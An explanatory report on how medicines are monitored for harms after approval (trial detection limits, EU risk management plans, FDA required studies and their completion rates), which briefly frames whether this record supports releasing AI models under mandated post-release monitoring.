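# Monitoring medicines after approval, and whether its record supports releasing AI models under mandated monitoring

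## Why medicines are approved before all their risks are known

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms, especially once they are on sale. A company that wants to sell a new medicine first tests it in clinical trials and submits the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union. The regulator weighs the benefits and risks found in the trials. Trials are too small and too short to reveal every risk, so regulators attach requirements to many approvals. The company may have to run further studies, restrict who can prescribe the medicine, or complete a later trial on which the approval depends.

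Most new medicines approved in the EU between 2011 and 2023 had been given to fewer than 2,000 people before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had received each of 498 such medicines. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The number for ordinary medicines has changed little in decades. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) found a median of 1,708 for EU approvals between 2000 and 2010, and cites a British count of 1,480 from the late 1980s.

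### What a trial can rule out

Suppose that n people take a medicine in its trials and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk per person is p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make it very unlikely, and by convention statisticians discard any value of p that gives it a chance below 5%. The largest value left standing solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If none of n people suffers the harm, the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and recommended it for any n above 30.

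If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its risk could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,000 (3/3,000). At the upper bound, a million users would suffer 1,000 cases.

If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the chance that none of the 3,000 trial patients experiences it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore only 26%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need about 30,000 patients. The table applies both calculations to the medians that Bouwman and colleagues report. Its groups overlap because an orphan medicine can also have a conditional authorisation, which the EU grants on incomplete data.

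| Group of medicines | Median people studied | Upper bound on risk if no case appears | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 | 62% |
| Non-orphan medicines | 1,787 | 1 in 600 | 16% |
| Standard authorisation | 1,349 | 1 in 450 | 13% |
| Conditional authorisation | 487 | 1 in 160 | 5% |
| Orphan medicines | 333 | 1 in 110 | 3% |

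These figures slightly overstate how well the trials can detect harms, because the counts include healthy volunteers and anyone who took a single dose. They also hold only if the investigators would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on harms, recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

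It is also easy to err in the other direction and treat the bound as an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the likely risk. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect is discovered only after approval, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to derive the frequency stated on the drug's label. The label can then make a harm that no trial patient suffered look more common than it is.

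Even when a case is seen, it can be hard to tell whether the medicine caused it, because most harms that medicines cause also happen to people who never took them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, set its sample size at 1,250 patients partly by the rule of three, under which finding no liver injuries would put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such injuries were expected in a group like this even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group to measure the background rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable people who did not receive the product.

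Some fairly common harms are as hard to detect as rare ones because they also happen to people who don't take the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that if 1 in 1,000 people would have an event anyway, a trial needs about 1,060 people in each arm to detect a tenfold increase and about 23,500 in each arm to detect a doubling. Their main example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups of its trials had a heart attack, and a pooled analysis in 2007 estimated that the drug raised the odds by 43%. A single trial would need around 60,000 patients to confirm an increase of that size.

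Trials are also limited by time. For long-term medicines that treat diseases that are not life-threatening, regulators have followed the E1 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) since the mid-1990s. It recommends testing the medicine in at least 1,000 to 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. The text published by PMDA, the Japanese regulator, explains that most adverse effects first appear within a few months, and that the six-month group should be large enough to show delayed effects that occur in 0.5% to 5% of patients. FDA's copy describes the one-year number as "to a large extent a judgement". If none of the 100 patients has a particular adverse effect during the year, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 3%. Duijnhoven and colleagues consider 100 patients far too few and want 1,000 to 1,500 followed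 long term.

Many medicines do not meet even the existing standard. Bouwman and colleagues report that the share of non-orphan medicines for long-term use that fall short has risen from 20% to 46%. The trend is less clear than these figures suggest. According to their table, 44 of the 71 medicines counted as short in the later cohort had at least 1,000 patients in total and lacked only a usable six-month figure in the public assessment report. In the earlier cohort, this was true of 2 out of 15.

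Short trials can miss long-term risks, as happened with Picato, a gel for a sun-related skin condition. Its developers tested it in 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. The EU approved it in 2012. It left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer, a link that testing more people for three days would not have revealed.

Regulators could demand much larger and longer trials. Duijnhoven and colleagues accept that there is a case for including more patients, but point out that such trials are expensive and would delay new medicines, a delay that most patients and doctors would not accept. Delay also harms people whom an effective medicine would have helped. Regulators therefore approve medicines and learn more about their risks later. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers 1999 to 2018, found that 69% of the US orphan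 drugs it studied had at least one safety-related change to their labelling after approval. Withdrawal is much rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new substances Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, 19 for safety reasons.

In the recent EU cohort, only Picato was withdrawn for a stated safety reason. The companies behind 41 other withdrawn products gave commercial reasons. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the EU's monitoring plans have been adequate, which is generous, since a system that missed harms would also produce few safety withdrawals.

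### Waiting for reports and searching records

The oldest way to find harms after approval is passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for doctors, patients and companies to report suspected harms. FDA receives about 6 million such reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to cosmetics. In 2026 it began merging the seven databases that held them into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Passive surveillance covers a whole country at little cost, and it works well when an event is so unusual that a doctor immediately suspects the drug. A cluster of reports can amount to a safety signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not strong enough to prove that it does.

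The weakness of these reports is that someone has to connect the harm to the drug. Suppose a million patients like those in the rosiglitazone trials took the drug for as long as the trials lasted. About 3,600 would have heart attacks without it, and the estimated increase in risk would add roughly 1,500. Doctors would not find a heart attack in a patient with diabetes unusual, so few would report it. The regulator would not know how many cases had gone unreported or, from the reports alone, how many people had taken the drug, so it could not calculate a rate to compare with the background rate.

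Active surveillance means searching health records for harms in a defined population, so that analysts count both the cases and the people exposed. They can then compare users of a drug with similar people who did not take it, and detect an excess of 1,500 heart attacks even if no doctor suspected the drug. The comparison can still mislead, because doctors do not prescribe at random, and people who receive a new drug may be sicker than people who receive an old one. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that it may be impossible to remove such distortions completely. Both methods also find a harm only after patients have suffered it.

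### The legal tools

The modern US framework dates from 2007, when Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, largely in response to the withdrawal of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) three years earlier. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had recommended that Congress make sure FDA could require companies to assess and manage risks after approval (reprinted in its *Challenges for the FDA*, 2007). The Act renewed the fees that help pay for FDA's reviews, expanded the public register of clinical trials, and gave FDA three main powers over drug safety.

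- **Required studies.** FDA may order a company to run a study or trial in order to assess a known serious risk, assess signals of one, or look for an unexpected one where the data point to the possibility. The result is a postmarketing requirement (PMR), a study or trial that the company is legally bound to do after approval.
- **Safety programmes.** FDA may make the sale of a drug conditional on a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme that the company runs to keep the drug's benefits above its risks.
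- **A surveillance system.** Congress told FDA to build a system for active surveillance using insurance claims and other health data, with the goal of covering 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. FDA's answer was Sentinel.

The Act ranks these sources of evidence. FDA may order a study only after it determines that adverse event reports and the surveillance system will not be enough, and it may order a clinical trial only after it determines that a study will not be enough. Once a drug is on the market, FDA also needs new safety information to issue a new order. Each order carries a timetable, and a company that misses it without good cause breaks the law and may not ship the drug across state lines. FDA decides what counts as good cause. The power to require studies took effect on 25 March 2008, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.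 The Act also lets FDA order a change to a drug's label when new safety information emerges, after a short negotiation with the company.

Since 2005 the EU has required companies to file a risk management plan (RMP) for each new medicine. The plan lists the medicine's important risks and the gaps in knowledge about it, and sets out how the company will study and reduce them. A regulator must approve the plan and can require changes to it. In the cohort Bouwman and colleagues studied, 82% of medicines came to market with a plan that included some activity beyond routine monitoring.

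### Monitoring as an addition and as a substitute

These tools serve two different purposes. One is to supplement a full set of trials. The trials have shown that the medicine works and have measured its common side effects, and surveillance looks for harms that no feasible trial could have found, such as one that affects 1 patient in 10,000. If surveillance fails, a rare harm goes undetected, but doctors still have sound evidence of the benefit.

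In the other, monitoring substitutes for evidence that nobody has gathered yet. The regulator approves a medicine based on smaller or shorter trials, or on an indirect measure of benefit, and relies on later studies to provide the rest. Examples are the EU's conditional authorisation and the United States' accelerated approval, which rests on a measure thought likely to predict benefit. Smaller trials can miss harms that are not rare. With 487 patients, the median for conditional authorisations, a side effect that affects 1 person in 500 has a 38% chance of not appearing before approval. With the 1,349 patients of a standard authorisation, that chance is 7%. If the later studies are late or never done, doctors may not know whether the medicine works or how safe it is.

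Regulators increasingly rely on monitoring after approval as a substitute for testing before it. The median number of people studied before an EU approval fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the drop to more medicines for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients, and to wider use of faster approval routes. In the United States, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market, and approvals based on fewer and shorter trials. It cites studies that associate faster approval with more safety problems afterwards. Some reformers would go further with "adaptive licensing", which Duijnhoven and colleagues discuss with some sympathy. Under this system, a medicine would have to meet a lower standard at first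 and would keep its approval only if continuing research supported it.

The type of authorisation does not determine which purpose monitoring serves. The COVID-19 vaccines that received conditional authorisation in the EU had been given to a median of 18,904 people beforehand, more than ten times the figure for a typical medicine with a standard authorisation. But for some very rare diseases, there may never be enough patients for a large trial, and the alternative to approval on limited evidence is no approved treatment.

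Governments now face a similar choice with AI models. They could allow a developer to release a model before tests have established what it can do, on condition that the developer monitors the model in use and reports and acts on what it finds. Whether the record of medicines supports such a policy depends on how well the duties attached to drug approvals have worked, and on whether monitoring would add to thorough testing of the model or replace it.

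## EU risk management plans and their lists of unresolved risks

An EU risk management plan centres on a list of safety concerns, which covers known harms, suspected harms and gaps in knowledge. The list records which questions were open at approval, so anyone can check years later how many have been answered.

Module V of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) sets out the rules for EU risk management plans. A plan has seven parts. The main ones are Part II (the safety specification), Part III (the pharmacovigilance plan) and Part V (the risk minimisation measures). The others contain a product description, plans for any further studies of whether the product works, a plain-language summary for publication, and annexes such as study protocols.

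### The parts of a plan

In the safety specification, the company sets out what it knows about the medicine's safety. It summarises the animal tests, counts the people who took the medicine in trials by age, sex and dose, and describes relevant groups that the trials left out, such as pregnant women or people with kidney disease. It also describes the people expected to take the medicine and their background rates of illness, such as how often men with prostate cancer have heart attacks.

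For each known or suspected harm, the company then describes how strong the evidence is, how serious and frequent the harm is, and how it affects the balance of benefit and risk. It must also explain why it left other risks off the list. EMA expects the company to leave this first assessment unchanged after approval and to justify later additions and removals separately, which preserves a record of what the company and the regulator thought at the start.

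In the pharmacovigilance plan, the company explains how it will find out whether the suspected harms are real, how often the known ones occur, and whether the medicine is safe in the groups that the trials left out. Every medicine gets routine monitoring, mainly through passive surveillance and searching the reports for safety signals. The company can strengthen this by following up reports of a particular harm with a detailed questionnaire, or by comparing the number of reported cases with the number expected from the background rate.

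If routine monitoring cannot answer a question, the company adds studies, which range from laboratory work to clinical trials, and sets a date for each final report. EMA sorts them into three categories:

- **Category 1** studies are conditions of the authorisation, because the results are key to the balance of benefit and risk.
- **Category 2** studies are specific obligations attached to a conditional authorisation, or to an authorisation under exceptional circumstances, which the EU grants when a company cannot be expected ever to supply full data.
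- **Category 3** studies are any others that the regulator requires, either to investigate a listed concern or to find out whether a safety measure works.

Companies face penalties if they neglect a study in category 1 or 2. EMA describes category 3 studies as "legally enforceable", but they are not conditions of the authorisation.

The risk minimisation measures are meant to reduce harm while these questions remain open, and afterwards if necessary. Most are routine. The label can carry a warning about a side effect, or an instruction to doctors, such as testing a patient's blood before starting treatment. The regulator can require a prescription or restrict the medicine to hospitals. Small packs make overdose harder and bring patients back to the doctor sooner. Additional measures include educational material, alert cards that patients carry, and pregnancy prevention programmes like the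 one for the epilepsy drug valproate. EMA wants these additional measures only where they are essential for safe and effective use, and the company must say how it will assess whether they work.

### What puts a harm on the list

EMA has a separate test for each of the three categories of safety concern. The table gives the tests and the grounds on which a company can take an entry off the list.

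| Category | Test | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Important identified risk | There is sufficient scientific evidence that the medicine causes the harm, and the harm is likely to affect the balance of benefit and risk. It usually calls for further study or for specific precautions. | The risk is well understood and under control. For example, no additional studies are outstanding, or the precautions have become standard medical practice. |
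| Important potential risk | There is scientific evidence to suspect that the medicine causes the harm, but not enough to conclude that it does. If confirmed, the harm would affect the balance of benefit and risk. It usually calls for further study. | New data do not support the suspicion, the harm turns out to matter less to patients than expected, or no monitoring is likely to reveal more. If the evidence grows stronger, the entry becomes an important identified risk. |
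| Missing information | Too little is known to tell whether the medicine's safety is different in a particular group of patients or an expected kind of use, and there is a scientific reason to think that it might be. | Enough data have arrived, or no feasible monitoring is likely to reveal more. |

The list is therefore much shorter than the list of side effects on a medicine's label. A headache that the medicine definitely causes does not belong in the plan if it would not change anyone's decision to use the medicine. A rare liver injury that the company only suspects may belong there, because confirming it could lead doctors to test patients regularly or stop prescribing the medicine.

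A company can suspect a risk before any patient has been harmed. If an animal test reveals a harm that could also occur in people, the company should consider it a potential risk. If similar medicines carry an important risk, the company must either list it or present evidence that its product is different.

A gap in the data counts as missing information only if there is reason to expect that the patients who weren't studied will react differently. For example, trials often exclude people with severe kidney disease. This gap belongs on the list if the kidneys remove most of the medicine, because it could build up in these patients' blood, but there may be little reason to list it if the kidneys remove hardly any. Once there is evidence of a particular harm in an excluded group, the company should list that harm as a risk.

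The company writes the list and regulators check it. The company has an interest in keeping the list short, because an entry can lead to an expensive study or a warning that reduces sales. For medicines authorised across the whole EU, EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) reviews safety, and a member called the rapporteur leads the assessment of each product and can ask the company for changes. After approval, the company must keep reviewing new safety data and update the plan when the data change what is known about the medicine's risks. EMA advises a fuller review of the list when the authorisation comes up for renewal after five years, and again about eight or nine years after approval, when makers of generic copies usually begin to apply. The second review also affects those copies, because EMA expects a generic to have the same list unless its maker can justify a difference.

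### Myocarditis and the Comirnaty plan

The plan for Comirnaty, the COVID-19 vaccine developed by Pfizer and BioNTech, shows how a new harm gets onto the list. The EU authorised the vaccine on 21 December 2020. By 25 March 2021, people in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, had received more than 45 million doses, according to EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update COMIRNATY* (2021). At authorisation, the list did not include myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart).

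Cases of myocarditis and pericarditis came to light during the vaccination campaigns. EMA's *Updated Signal assessment report on Myocarditis, pericarditis with Tozinameran* (2021), which uses the vaccine's generic name, dates PRAC's first recommendation on the signal to 10 June 2021. In response to a further recommendation on 8 July, the company added myocarditis and pericarditis to the plan as an important identified risk and submitted the change in August as version 2.3. The rapporteur assessed the draft and asked for more information, and the company returned a revised version dated 24 September with details of a further study. *BNT162b2 Risk Management Plan* (2021), named after the vaccine's development code, records these steps.

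The new entry therefore reached the plan about nine months after authorisation, as an identified risk that had never been listed as a potential one. The list could not have provided advance warning of this harm, because a company can list only risks that somebody has reason to suspect.

The category of missing information partly makes up for this. An entry such as "use in pregnancy" names a group of patients instead of a harm, so a study of that group can uncover something that nobody had thought of. But this works only if the harm occurs in a group that somebody considered worth studying separately. The vaccine's list in November 2022, which appears in *BNT162b2 + BNT162b2 BA.1 + BNT162b2 BA.4-5 Risk Management Plan* (2022), had the following entries:

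- **Important identified risk:** myocarditis and pericarditis.
- **Important potential risk:** vaccine-associated enhanced disease, in which a vaccinated person who becomes infected falls more seriously ill than they would have without the vaccine.
- **Missing information:** use in pregnancy and while breastfeeding, in people with weakened immune systems, in frail people with other illnesses, and in people with autoimmune or inflammatory disorders; interaction with other vaccines; and long-term safety.

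Myocarditis after vaccination mainly affects young men, usually within days. Healthy young men are not among the groups listed as missing information, and an entry on long-term safety would not prompt anyone to look for a harm that appears in the first week. Regulators found the risk through monitoring that applies to every medicine, whatever is on its list. Under EMA's guideline, the search for signals is routine work and is not limited to the listed concerns.

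The plan was more clearly useful once the harm was on the list, because it organised the research into that harm. One study, C4591009, used American data to look for a set of possible harms, including myocarditis and pericarditis, in people who had received the original vaccine. It was both an FDA postmarketing requirement and a category 3 study in the EU plan. EMA notes in its assessment of the results that the company submitted two interim reports before the final one.

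The November 2022 list also shows how slowly some questions are settled. Almost two years after authorisation, and after one of the largest vaccination campaigns in history, seven of its eight entries were still suspected harms or gaps in knowledge. The entry on pregnant women, for example, meant that the company and the regulator had not yet closed the question, not that nobody had studied them. The company has continued to revise the plan as it adapts the vaccine to new variants. Version 17.0 of *COMIRNATY (COVID-19 mRNA VACCINE) RISK MANAGEMENT PLAN* draws on safety reports up to June 2025.

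### How many of the questions get answered

Ordinary medicines have far fewer users than a vaccine given to hundreds of millions of people and attract much less research, so such a vaccine is a poor guide to what happens with them. The main evidence on ordinary medicines comes from Vermeer, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2014), in *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance*. They followed the safety concerns in the EU plans for 48 newly approved drugs. Five years after approval, 20.7% of the initial uncertainties had been resolved. New uncertainties were added at a similar rate, so the total stayed about the same.

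At that pace, companies resolve about 4.5% of the remaining questions each year. If the pace never changed, doctors would still be waiting for answers to half of the original questions 15 years after approval. This extrapolation is only a rough guide, because the rate could rise as long studies finish or fall as only the hardest questions remain.

The steady addition of new uncertainties is not a failure, because a plan that never gained any would suggest that nobody was looking. Drugs also gain new uses, each of which can expose a different group of patients. In a later Japanese study, *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, 15 of 38 drugs gained at least one new use in the eight years after approval. The low rate at which uncertainties are resolved is harder to excuse. Vermeer and colleagues call the gain in knowledge relatively modest and see room for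 improvement, but accept that monitoring has to be feasible and proportionate to the risk.

The 20.7% resolution rate also does not measure how often the original suspicions were right, because it combines different outcomes. A company can resolve a potential risk by confirming it or ruling it out, and the information that fills a gap in knowledge can be reassuring or worrying. A high share of confirmed harms would mean that the lists predict real dangers well, while a high share of refuted ones would mean that regulators were listing suspicions broadly. Broad listing could be sensible for severe harms but costly if each suspicion required its own study.

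The evidence is also old. The drugs that Vermeer and colleagues followed came to market in the first years after the EU introduced the plans in 2005, when companies and regulators had little experience with them. Most of the recent work comes from Japan, which has required similar plans for new drugs since 2013. The Japanese study of 38 drugs started from 333 safety concerns, almost nine per drug: 155 identified risks, 119 potential risks and 59 pieces of missing information. More than half of the entries at approval were open questions about whether a harm was real or whether the drug was safe for a group of patients. Even in Japan, research on the plans remains limited after more than a decade, according to *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans*.

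### Shorter lists

By the mid-2010s, many plans had become long. A company might list every group its trials had excluded, along with side effects doctors already knew how to handle, and repeat material from its other safety reports. In 2017, von Bruchhausen and Schirp, who write safety documents for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, complained of plans that overwhelm readers with risk information they can find elsewhere. If a list contains 20 entries of very unequal importance, readers can easily miss the two that matter most, and the company spends time and money on all 20.

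EMA consulted on a second revision of Module V in 2016 and put it into effect on 31 March 2017. The tests in the table above come from this revision and are stricter than the earlier ones. Previously, a risk was important if it "could have an impact" on the balance of benefit and risk, or if it had implications for public health. An identified risk must now be likely to have such an impact, and would usually need further study or specific precautions. A gap in knowledge used to count as missing information if it could be clinically significant, but the company now needs a scientific reason to expect a different result in the group concerned.

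EMA also clarified that it expects companies to remove entries from the list as knowledge grows. *Risk Management Plans* describes how one company reassessed the lists in its existing plans. Some deletions are uncontroversial. If a plan already lists cancer as a risk, a separate entry for patients who have had cancer may add nothing. Other deletions have drawbacks. A company can remove "use in paediatric patients" if the medicine is not authorised for children, but doctors sometimes prescribe such medicines to children. Under the revised rules, a company that lists this kind of use as a risk has to name the harm it might cause. That makes the entry easier to investigate, but it leaves out the often reasonable worry that children may react in ways nobody has foreseen.

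The revision also makes the length of a list a less useful measure of progress. A company can now remove a potential risk or a gap in knowledge because no feasible monitoring is likely to reveal more about it. This has a practical justification, since an entry that leads to no study or precaution serves little purpose in a planning document, but removing the entry leaves the question unanswered. If someone repeated Vermeer and colleagues' study today and found that far more of the original entries had gone after five years, they would have to check why each was removed before concluding that companies were learning faster.

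Doctors can also lose track of an unresolved risk once it is no longer in the plan. In Japan, the plan can end when the regulator re-examines a drug some years after approval. Kameyama, Ide and Maeda (2026) point out in *Important potential risks not reflected in Japanese drug labeling* that many health professionals rely on the package insert for safety information. If the insert doesn't mention an unresolved risk, they may have no easy way to learn about it after the plan ends. The EU does not end its plans at a fixed date, but doctors there could similarly lose track of a potential risk that nobody could investigate if a company removes it from the plan and the label has never mentioned it.

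It is unclear how much companies have used their new freedom to shorten the lists. Von Bruchhausen and Schirp, who have to write such plans, welcomed the revision but doubted whether companies would consider their evidence strong enough to justify removals and whether regulators would agree. The rules may soon change again. In November 2024, EMA was drafting a third revision and hoped to open it for public consultation in 2025 (EMA, 2024). As of August 2026, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page showed no document under consultation, and the tests from 2017 still applied.

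## Studies required after approval and how many are finished

Answering many of the open questions in a risk management plan requires a study. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can order the company to do one. FDA publishes a yearly count of how many required studies are on schedule.

### How FDA makes a study binding

In 2007, Congress gave FDA the power to order safety studies under section 505(o)(3) of the federal drug law. FDA can use this power only if neither adverse event reports nor ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis, the part of Sentinel that Congress required) can answer the safety question. It can order a clinical trial, in which the investigators decide who receives the drug, only if a less demanding study, such as an analysis of medical records, would not be enough.

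Adverse event reports may be enough when a harm is rare, begins soon after the patient starts the drug and has a low background rate, according to ACRP's *FDA revises clinical trial expectations for approved drugs* (2019), a trade association's summary of FDA's draft guidance. By contrast, cancer caused by long-term treatment develops slowly, and cancer is common in people who never took the drug. In a letter about the use of tofacitinib (Xeljanz) for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, FDA told the manufacturer that such reports "will not be sufficient" to assess a signal of cancer. FDA also found ARIA insufficient 197 times between 2016 and 2021, according to *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (2023).

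FDA staff also have to explain why a question can wait until after approval. FDA's internal *PMR/PMC Development Template* lists reasons such as a life-threatening condition, an unmet need, a need for long-term data, and a concern that is only theoretical. Some of these describe questions that no feasible trial could have settled before approval, while others are reasons to approve the drug even though a trial could have settled the question.

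The company usually proposes the study's timetable, and FDA reviews it. The timetable normally includes dates for the final study protocol, the last patient's last assessment, and the final report.

Unlike a requirement, a postmarketing commitment is a study that a company has agreed to in writing but that no statute or regulation compels. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 15% of commitments for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were clinical studies, while most concerned product quality. FDA can also require studies under other laws, such as studies in children, trials to confirm a drug's benefit, and studies of drugs approved on animal data.

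### What FDA's status labels mean

The company must report on each study every year, and FDA gives the study one of seven labels. The table explains the labels and shows how many open safety requirements under section 505(o)(3) had each one on 30 September 2024, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

| Label | Meaning | Open safety requirements |
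|---|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not started, and its planned start date has not passed. | 334 |
| Ongoing | The study is under way and on or ahead of schedule. | 213 |
| Submitted | FDA has the final report but has not yet closed the requirement. | 120 |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule. | 217 |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not submitted a final report. | 1 |
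| Fulfilled | FDA has confirmed in writing that the company met the requirement. | Closed |
| Released | FDA has freed the company from the requirement because the study is no longer feasible or useful, or because the company has formally withdrawn the application. | Closed |

FDA judges delay against the original schedule, even if it has since agreed that the company needs more time. But if FDA extends the deadline for a study in children, the new date replaces the old one and the study can count as on schedule again.

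### Penalties and their use

The law excuses a missed date if the company has good cause. In its draft guidance *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), FDA proposes to accept an excuse only if the problem directly caused the missed date, was outside the company's control, and could not reasonably have been foreseen when the timetable was set. An unexpected drug shortage could qualify, as could FDA's own delay in reviewing a protocol. A lack of money or staff would not qualify, nor would a company's claim that it didn't know about the requirement when it bought the drug.

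FDA can respond with a letter, a fine, or a charge that the drug is misbranded, which triggers the ban on shipping it. Fines go up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. If the company keeps breaking the rules after a written notice, the fine is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. Reaching the $10 million maximum would take about a year. For a drug that sells for $1 billion a year, that is less than four days' sales. Stopping shipments would hurt the company far more, but it would also deprive patients of the drug.

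In the documented cases, FDA sent letters. In 2012, it sent a warning letter to a company that had not submitted a required protocol and final report, and Law Journal Newsletters (2012) took this as evidence that the agency would enforce the rules. In 2019, it warned Lymol Medical for not submitting a report on lead in its sterile talc powder. Lymol had already ignored reminders and received a further letter for not responding, according to FDAnews' *FDA Warns Lymol Medical for Failing Postmarketing Step* (2019).

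Perrigo's case is more revealing because the company openly declined to do a required study. In 2015, FDA ordered makers of testosterone products to investigate whether the products cause heart attacks and similar events. Other manufacturers formed a consortium to run a joint study, but Perrigo did not join. It missed the June 2016 deadline for a protocol of its own and asked FDA to waive the requirement because of the "undue financial burden". *FDA Cites Perrigo for Missing Postmarketing Requirement Deadline* (Mezher, 2018) reports that FDA rejected the request and considered the product misbranded. FDA told the company this two years after the deadline, in an untitled letter, which it uses for violations that are not serious enough for a warning letter. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

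### The EU's post-authorisation safety studies

The EU equivalent is the post-authorisation safety study (PASS), in which a company investigates a harm from an authorised medicine, confirms the medicine's safety, or checks whether a safety measure works. These studies fall into the three categories used in risk management plans, depending mainly on how much the authorisation relies on the result. The US legal test is instead whether a cheaper source of evidence could answer the question. A single study can serve both systems, as the American study of myocarditis after Comirnaty did.

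The share of EU studies that finish on time is harder to establish. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (2020) found that 61% of the EMA's obligations for cancer drugs with provisional approvals were late, meaning that the company had submitted the results after the deadline or the study was behind schedule, compared with 40% of the corresponding FDA obligations. Neither figure is a good guide to safety studies of ordinary medicines, many of which could be faster because they use existing health records instead of recruiting patients.

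### How many studies are finished

FDA had 885 open safety requirements in September 2024, and 25% of them were off schedule. That figure understates the delays, because more than a third of the 885 were studies not yet due to start. Of the rest, 40% were off schedule. FDA does not separate delays with good cause from those without, or publish how late the delayed studies are. It also relies on companies to report their progress, and it did not receive 101 of the 750 annual reports due that year.

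A count of open studies can overstate or understate delay. Studies that finish promptly leave the count while late ones stay in it, which exaggerates delay. But a study that finishes late moves from "delayed" to "submitted", which FDA counts as on schedule. It is better to follow all the requirements FDA issued in one year. FDA provides the data for this, although the data combine safety requirements with the other kinds.

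FDA issued 316 study requirements in fiscal year 2018. Six to seven years later, companies had fulfilled 35% and submitted final reports for another 6%. FDA had released them from 20%, and 24% were delayed. The remaining 15% were pending or ongoing, and still on schedule. Companies fulfilled 69% of the 100 commitments from the same year. These figures exclude commitments about manufacturing, so simple quality checks do not explain the higher rate. Companies may agree more readily to studies that are easy to finish, but legal force alone does not get studies done.

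FDA can also close a requirement that the company has not fulfilled. It closed 237 requirements in the 2024 fiscal year, and companies had fulfilled 66% of them. FDA replaced another 8% with revised requirements and dropped 26% because the study was no longer feasible or the product had been withdrawn.

Completion rates have not obviously improved since the early years of the 2007 law. MedShadow's *Many required postmarketing studies new drugs never completed* describes an analysis by Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues of 614 studies that FDA required in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% and had not started about 20%. In the 2018 group, companies had submitted final reports for 52% of the requirements, excluding those that were released. The two groups may contain different kinds of studies, so the similarity is only suggestive.

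A recent study by Siebert and colleagues appears to contradict this. They examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found that companies had completed 86% of 88 postmarketing trials by the end of 2023 (reported in Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*). But FDA issues about 300 requirements a year, so 88 trials can be only a small part of the total. The high completion rate may reflect the kind of trial the researchers could trace.

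They also found that by the end of 2025, companies had published the results of 88% of the completed trials. The share was 94% for trials that tested whether a drug works and 75% for safety trials. FDA still receives the results of unpublished trials, but doctors and outside researchers may not be able to examine them.

The best data on the length of delays come from studies in children, which often measure effectiveness as well as safety. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA for novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2023* found that companies had completed only 24% of 222 studies by the original deadline. The FDA had extended the deadlines for 57% of the studies, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies should have completed 92% of the studies but had completed 60%. Safety studies in adults may be faster, since it is often hard to recruit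 children for trials.

### Why studies run late

Recruitment is a common problem, and a drug's arrival on the market can make it worse because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that may assign them to something else. FDA accepts that recruitment can also become harder if a better alternative appears or if new side effects are added to the label and the trial's consent form.

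A study based on health records can be done without volunteers, but only once enough people have taken the drug. Researchers need about 30,000 users to be likely to see a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, so a drug that gains 3,000 new users a year would take ten years to reach that number. The delay does less damage in this case because few people are taking the drug.

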